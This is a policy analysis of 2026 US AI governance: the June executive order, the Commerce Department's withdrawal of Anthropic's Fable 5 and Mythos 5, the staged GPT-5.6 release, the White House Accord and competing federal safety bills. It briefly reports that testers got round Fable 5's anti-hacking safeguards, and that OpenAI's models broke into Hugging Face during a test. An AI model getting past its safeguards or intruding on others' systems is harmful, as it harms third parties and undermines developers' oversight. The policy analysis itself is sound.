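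*New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) links the order that Trump signed in June to reports of AI models' hacking abilities. Hacking probably influenced officials more than other AI dangers did because the government already has agencies that deal with it. The National Security Agency (NSA) can test whether a model is able to break into a copy of a real network, while nobody can test as directly whether a model would escape human control. Banks and utilities also had reason to want protection, so not all business interests favored a quick release.

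### The June executive order

Trump nearly signed a stricter order in May. The draft asked developers to share their models with the government for up to 90 days before release. He cancelled the signing on 21 May, when technology executives were already at the White House for the ceremony. Arnold & Porter (2026) report that he worried the order would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones.

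The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days. Some industry officials had asked for 14 days, according to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm that compared the two texts. They got about four-fifths of the reduction they wanted. The only other notable change BGR found was a new requirement that agencies consult the commerce secretary.

The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a review in which the NSA would test a model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark and the NSA's director would decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days. After that, the developer would give the model to "trusted partners", which it would choose with the government, so that these partners could strengthen their defences early.

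The law firm King & Spalding says the 30 days end at the public release, but under the order they end at the release to partners. If the public release followed three weeks later, the public would get the model about seven weeks after the government did.

Developers don't have to take part. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security points out that Trump couldn't have created one by executive order without a statute to base it on. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other weaknesses, including that major developers could decline to join and that agencies got no new money for the work. The benchmark also measures only hacking, so a model dangerous in some other way wouldn't qualify. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took this as a sign that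 the administration still had little desire to regulate the industry.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model for the general public with safeguards against hacking. A related model, Mythos 5, was Anthropic's strongest for cybersecurity. Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 found a way round the safeguards that gave access to the model's full hacking ability, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, one of them told Axios, as quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

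At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model in the United States or abroad. The company switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that there was little threat. The government had given the company evidence of only one workaround, and only verbally. The workaround amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and Anthropic said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do this just as well. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new frontier releases. The administration accused the company of "recklessness".

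Outsiders can't easily judge who was right, because the government's letter gave no details of the threat. The technology adds to the difficulty, since a programmer who wants to repair a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it may both start by asking a model to find it. Developers can't completely block criminals from doing this without frustrating programmers too.

Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models through its cloud, so it stood to lose money from a withdrawal, though it also makes competing models. Amazon said that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. If its warning did lead to the order, a large company moved policy towards more control by providing technical knowledge that officials lacked.

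On 26 June the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after it went offline. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. DW reports these terms from a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who added that he could reimpose the controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

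### Is using a model an export?

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for something. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis uncertain. Officials relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but they barred foreigners of every nationality. They also cited the 2018 export control law's section on interim controls for emerging technology.

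Even if the government may control these models, it isn't clear that letting someone type questions into one counts as an export. Under the rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable's users see only its answers, not its weights (the numbers that make up the model). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has traditionally not counted cloud computing as an export, and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

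The government could answer that access to Fable eventually gives away the technology, because a rival can train its own model on enough of Fable's answers. The essay's counterexample is compiled software, which is exempt from the rules on release to foreigners inside the country even though engineers can, with much effort, turn it back into source code.

Biden's diffusion rule would have created a control category for model weights, which might have given BIS a firmer basis for acting. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in 2025, sparing the industry a published regulation, but acted by secret letter a year later.

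The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Anthropic negotiated and had its models back a week later, sooner than most courts would have ruled. Officials can therefore win a dispute like this one without a strong legal case, because a company loses customers every day it waits for a judge.

### GPT-5.6 and the argument that this is licensing

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news". OpenAI said it didn't think such a process should become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

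| | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Request to pause, then a compulsory export licence | Request to limit the release |
| Timing | Three days after Fable 5's launch | Before the launch |
| Who had access meanwhile | Nobody at first, then selected users of Mythos 5 | Selected partners |
| Time until clearance | 18 days | 12 days |
| Published conditions | Security work, reporting, cooperation on future models | None known |

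Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. The government now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, makes the same argument.

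Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Trump to publish it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare, outsiders still couldn't tell a month later which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether a developer could still share a model with foreign governments. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

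The government's request had much the same effect on OpenAI's release as licensing would have. Under a real licensing system it is illegal to release a model without permission, whereas OpenAI could have refused the request. But Anthropic had just turned down a similar request and lost two models within days, so OpenAI knew what might happen if it refused. OpenAI was also following a process that agencies had until August to design.

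Federal control over model releases lacks the features that make a licence predictable, such as a published standard, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as quoted by PYMNTS. Some people in the industry were soon yearning for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Biden's order had asked the largest developers for reports but didn't hold up releases.

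Secrecy also makes access to officials more valuable, as it does with chip licences. Conner warns that a president could clear a friend's model and delay a rival company's without anyone finding out. No evidence of this has emerged, though secrecy might prevent any from emerging.

### The Defense Department dispute, and equal treatment

Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court when the Commerce Department acted. Its 2025 contract with the Defense Department, worth up to $200 million, ruled out using Anthropic's models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree, and it refused.

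Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label designed for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage or spying. By the next day OpenAI had an agreement to supply models for classified systems. OpenAI said the agreement ruled out the same two uses, but it tied the limits more closely to existing law, which left the company less to decide.

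Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the department had relied on two different laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's instruction and one of the designations. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. In May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies, not including Anthropic, for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The administration was still defending the policy in court in August, according to the Center for American Progress.

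This history gives reason to suspect that the June order was a further punishment of Anthropic. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) takes the request to OpenAI two weeks later as showing that Anthropic wasn't being singled out. Anthropic's harsher treatment also has an innocent explanation, since OpenAI did what officials asked and Anthropic didn't.

However, in July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. The break-in did more visible harm than anyone has shown Fable's workaround to have done, yet the Commerce Department is not known to have imposed export controls on OpenAI. Controls on customers would not have stopped the attack, because it came from inside OpenAI's own testing, but an agency that invoked national security over a possible misuse might have been expected to respond to an actual break-in. Officials would probably have restricted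 some model that summer whoever had made it, but the feud probably made them quicker to coerce Anthropic.

The episode also counts against David Sacks's accusation that Anthropic was using fear to capture its regulators. Anthropic had done more than anyone to publicise what Mythos could do, and the government responded by taking Anthropic's products off the market. In its statement on the order, the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Such a statute would also bind Anthropic's competitors, and it would have given the company the notice and explanation it didn't get in June.

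### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord is one page long and provides for "four layers of controls and auditing". The layers are internal controls, an internal safety team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee.

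The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own model-safety team | End of December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for its technical controls | End of December 2026 |
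| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

The controls are meant partly to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face. But the companies choose their own auditors and set their own minimum standards, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

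A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". It might have some indirect legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could accuse a company of deception if it advertised an outside audit it never arranged. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force, so he would be enforcing promises his own colleagues negotiated. A company could also avoid most of the risk by promising little.

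A year after California's legislators dropped outside audits from SB 53, the largest developers agreed to hire auditors within months. This suggests that cost was never the main objection to audits. A state audit would have carried legal consequences, while a voluntary one lets the company decide what to do about any problems the auditor finds.

Dario Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's text mentions possible future laws or regulations, and the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

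The task force dates from 4 October. Another of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, had led the Defense Department's negotiations with Anthropic. The task force's report is due around 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' last deadline. One of the task force's purposes is to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

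### Trump's change of tone

On 14 September, three months after his administration had taken two models off the market as a security risk, Trump called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later, at the signing of the accord, he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he said AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

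He had moved from dismissing the danger to acknowledging it in about two months, but he still opposed binding rules. His statements have also been a poor guide to what the government does. The toughest federal action of the year came in June, when his administration's official position was that it did not oversee models.

### Did the government defy the companies or protect them?

The June restrictions are good evidence that the government will act against an AI company's wishes once a danger looks concrete. Officials shut off a product that Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people, during an investment boom that the administration had called essential to growth. A strict theory of structural power would not predict that. The China argument had stopped the May draft, but it did not prevent the June restrictions, even though RANE was warning that they could hand Chinese companies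 a victory. OpenAI's 12-day delay was about an eighth of the American lead over the best Chinese open-weight model, on Sebastian Raschka's December measure.

But companies have done much better on general rules. The review period shrank from 90 days to 30, the order disclaimed any licensing requirement, and the accord is voluntary. The companies signed it after months of reports about AI agents breaking into other people's systems, when public pressure for a law was unusually strong. At the White House, Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, and signing a voluntary accord is an easy way to do that.

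It's harder to show that the accord prevented a law. No known document shows the companies offering it in exchange for legislators' restraint, and Trump disliked regulation before anyone proposed the accord. Several bills in Congress would have made such controls statutory, but most bills fail anyway, so the companies may have made concessions to avoid a law that would not have passed.

The two readings are compatible. Business influence seems to have limited the government's willingness to write formal rules for all companies, but it gave much less protection to a single company that officials considered dangerous or uncooperative. The companies' success against formal rules may even have made it more likely that one of them would be singled out, since officials without rules to apply had to improvise.

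A dispute over codebreaking in early December suggests the limits of informal requests. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about weaknesses that their models had found in cryptography, and The New York Times reported that the NSA asked both companies to pause that research. On 5 December the companies jointly announced tighter limits on who could see the findings, but no pause. Two days earlier, the White House had said that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat", so officials had a weaker case for forcing the companies to stop than they had made in June.

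## Federal AI safety bills in 2026

When the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, it relied on export law because Congress had never said when the government may stop an AI model. Members of Congress proposed several bills in 2026, ranging from a permanent ban on superintelligent AI to measures that mostly fund testing and research. None had become law by early December. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, though its sponsors can reintroduce it.

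### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the strictest bill in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they published that month, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban such systems. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and developers would then need the department's approval to deploy a model. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

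Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, speaking for themselves rather than their employers. One of them, the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

The most serious objection, made in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), is that the bill would make existing AI illegal. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, which it defines as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Two of these are the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Sanders and Casar said when they announced the bill that today's models could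 already do both. By their own account, the bill would therefore outlaw models that companies already sell. Its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Because it bans possession, it could also apply to a university that had downloaded an open-weight model with one of these traits.

According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as unauthorised hacking, which suggests that developers could keep some models in use after changing them. Removing these capabilities may not be feasible, since a model's skill at hacking is hard to separate from its skill at fixing code. The sponsors also listed these capabilities among their reasons for the bill, so they would probably not mind that it covers current models. But a member of Congress who wants to stop future superintelligence may not want to vote against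 products that hundreds of millions of people use.

Some experts who want strong regulation also oppose the ban. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but argues in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a permanent ban by one country goes too far. The bill tells the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere, but the American ban would take effect long before other countries had agreed to anything.

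In November Casar suggested starting with a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The research group METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Casar told an interviewer that this "skinny bill" should be a priority for the next Congress and might win Republican votes, Reason reports. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which uses the term once and never defines it. A workable definition would have to distinguish an engineer who uses a model to write training code from a system that runs the research itself, and there are many stages in between.

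### Compulsory testing

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would have the Energy Department run tests on advanced models, some of them classified, and developers could deploy a model only if they took part. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises legislation. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the energy secretary could change that definition only with Congress's approval (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

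Developers would have to submit to testing, but they wouldn't have to pass. The department would use the results mainly to advise Congress on what to do next, and would consider nationalisation as one option. The bill has not become law either.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main safety bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists two more Republicans and another Democrat as sponsors and shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The science committee also has to consider it. As of early December, neither chamber is known to have voted on it.

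The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts more duties on richer developers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A company that has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish and follow a safety framework, and an outside auditor must check its compliance every year. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

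The annual auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, while the licensed verifier judges whether the framework is good enough, which means deciding whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The bill includes no method for weighing, for example, faster drug research against a small chance of an engineered pandemic. Each verifier would propose its own methods for the department to approve. Verifiers would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of losing their licence would be their main reason to be strict.

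The bill would fix some of the gaps in California's SB 53. Loss of control of a model would count as a critical incident even if nobody died or was injured, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its models' attack on Hugging Face. The bill's annual audit resembles the one that California's legislators dropped. But its revenue tests, like SB 53's, would exempt a well-funded laboratory with no product from most duties.

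Commerce could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. At the pace of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, two years later developers could match a 10^26-operation model with an eighth of the computing. Unless Congress amended the law, it would not cover the newer model.

Developers wouldn't need approval to release a model, but the commerce secretary could suspend one that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk would have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The secretary could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it on new findings. Courts couldn't review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. A company that defied an order could be fined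 $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison.

Anthropic's models were offline for 19 days in June. Under this bill, the government could have kept them offline for that long without going before a judge, but it would have had to give Anthropic its reasons and, if the company requested one, a hearing.

The emergency power would apply as soon as the bill became law, but verification would start much later. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, some developers might not have a verifier until the second half of 2028. The bill would charge developers a registration fee but provide no other money for the new office.

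### Preemption in exchange for federal rules

Obernolte and Trahan had published a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. It combined rules for frontier models with measures on jobs, research and cybersecurity, and would have overridden some state laws for three years. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the 269-page draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

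The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower but has no end date. States couldn't impose their own rules on disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. They could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI and enforce general laws, so the bill would probably allow suits like California's public nuisance suit against OpenAI. The text bars "new substantive obligations", and a state could argue that laws already in force are therefore exempt. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

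For a supporter of those laws, this is a much better offer than the 2025 moratorium, which came with no federal rules. State attorneys general could sue under the federal act, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The main risk is weak enforcement. The commerce secretary would appoint the official who writes the rules and licenses the verifiers, and if that official did little, states couldn't make up for it with their own rules.

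The June draft also protected whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act doesn't, although it leaves state whistleblower laws in place. Scott Peters, one of its Democratic sponsors, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Obernolte's office. Their input may explain the narrower preemption, but they probably didn't ask for weaker whistleblower protection. The sponsors may have left out the whistleblower provisions to keep the bill short.

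Marsha Blackburn, who helped defeat the moratorium, has her own plan to replace conflicting state rules. Her bill is the U.S. Senate's *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, and the initials of its full title spell "TRUMP AMERICA AI". It also includes measures for children and creators, the groups whose complaints had defeated the moratorium.

The lightest bills put few or no safety duties on developers. The Future of AI Innovation Act would give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, a basis in law. The June draft had included the bill's text. Ted Lieu's American Leadership in AI Act covers research, education and whistleblowers. It has bipartisan support but must go through seven House committees, according to the American Action Forum.

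### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic gave a few congressional offices a draft bill based on the federal framework it had been advocating since June. Politico published the draft on 16 October. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm, with the same limits of 50 people or $1 billion as the FRONTIER Act (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as extortion that a model commits without human oversight.

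Safety advocates objected most to how hard it would be to stop a model. The government would have to prove the danger in court, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), whereas under the FRONTIER Act the commerce secretary could act first and defend the decision later. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The events of June support this, because officials would have struggled to persuade a judge that the workaround in Fable 5's safeguards posed an imminent risk to more than 50 people.

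The FRONTIER Act would also reduce the government's current freedom, because it would be the only legal way to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. But in place of that freedom, it would give officials a power they could use within a day.

Critics also disliked the rules on evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence. Laboratories could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The FRONTIER Act has the same rule on paying annual auditors, but it also requires licensed verifiers for the largest developers. Commerce could revoke a verifier's licence for being too lenient. With registration alone, a developer could choose an evaluator with low standards, and an evaluator that wanted repeat business would have a reason to be lenient.

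The third complaint was about preemption. Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, according to Stanciuc. It made no similar concession about the court requirement. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the draft turned the company's published proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted, partly because ideas about slowing AI development were too new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a company's draft shows legislators what it would settle for. If the company best known for asking for regulation proposes weak terms, a member of Congress who wants stronger ones looks extreme.

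Anthropic had legitimate reasons to want a judge involved, given its disputes with the administration earlier in the year. Any company or citizen might worry about giving officials a power that courts can't review for weeks. A bill also has to be mild enough to win some Republican votes.

Those reasons don't explain why evaluators shouldn't need a licence. Anthropic's commercial interests explain that better, since it gains when rivals have to do safety work it already does, but loses when an outsider can find its work inadequate or delay its releases. David Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture therefore fits the draft poorly, because a company that wanted to exclude competitors would have written a licence that only rich laboratories could get. Compared with the FRONTIER Act, the draft is closer to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, although it would still add duties that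 no federal law imposes today.

### The main proposals compared

| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys a banned system | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for richer ones | Frontier laboratories |
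| Approval before release | Yes, after the pause | No, but testing is compulsory | No | No |
| Who evaluates | New AI department | Energy Department | Outside auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Registered outside evaluators, without a licence |
| What the government must show to block a model | That it is superintelligent or has a precursor trait | That the developer did not take part in testing | Imminent catastrophic risk, by its own finding at first | Imminent catastrophic risk, in court |
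| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day and prison for defying an emergency order | – |
| State laws overridden | None in the sponsors' summary | – | Disclosure, audit and incident rules on catastrophic risk | Some; Anthropic is rewriting the clause |
| Stage in December 2026 | Introduced in September | Introduced in 2025 | In House committees since July | Not introduced |

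### Which options the companies closed off

Public opposition to the ban's aim doesn't seem to be why it stalled. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, 64% of 2,000 American adults said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. Those respondents may not support a ban on current models, though, and experts who favour strong regulation disagree about the bill. Fortune considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Companies therefore had little need to fight the bill, though they surely would have if it had got further.

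Companies are more likely to have removed the option of requiring approval before a model's release. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models, and Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a licensing system that September. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. The bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced that autumn required only testing, and the FRONTIER Act doesn't require approval either.

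The industry's change of mind probably mattered, because senators could no longer cite Altman's support for licensing. But Republicans had also won the White House and the Senate in between, and DeepSeek had made delay look more dangerous. Licensing also has critics with no stake in an AI company, who doubt that officials can judge models well enough to approve them.

By September 2026 Altman was again among the executives at odds with Trump over their calls for government oversight, along with Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, according to Fortune. Such calls are compatible with many different policies. OpenAI has long preferred national rules to state ones, and lobbyists for Google and Meta wanted the 2025 moratorium. Jensen Huang has blamed state regulation for helping China. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia all signed the White House's voluntary accord, which doesn't commit any of them to supporting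 emergency orders or licensed verifiers. Nvidia has less at stake in the FRONTIER Act than in the ban, because the act would bind it only if it trained a frontier model itself, while a pause in AI development would hurt its chip sales.

Committee chairs can block a strict bill without help from companies. Sanders's data centre moratorium, for example, went to the Senate Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, 2026), whose chairman, Ted Cruz, had led the campaign to stop states from regulating AI. Democrats will choose the chairs from January 2027, so stricter bills should at least get hearings.

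Of the serious safety bills, the FRONTIER Act has the best chance of passing, because a Republican leads it and it offers companies a single set of rules. Trump may still object to it for a reason unrelated to business. It would bar the president from restricting a model over an imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's own process, and in June his administration found it useful to act without a set procedure.
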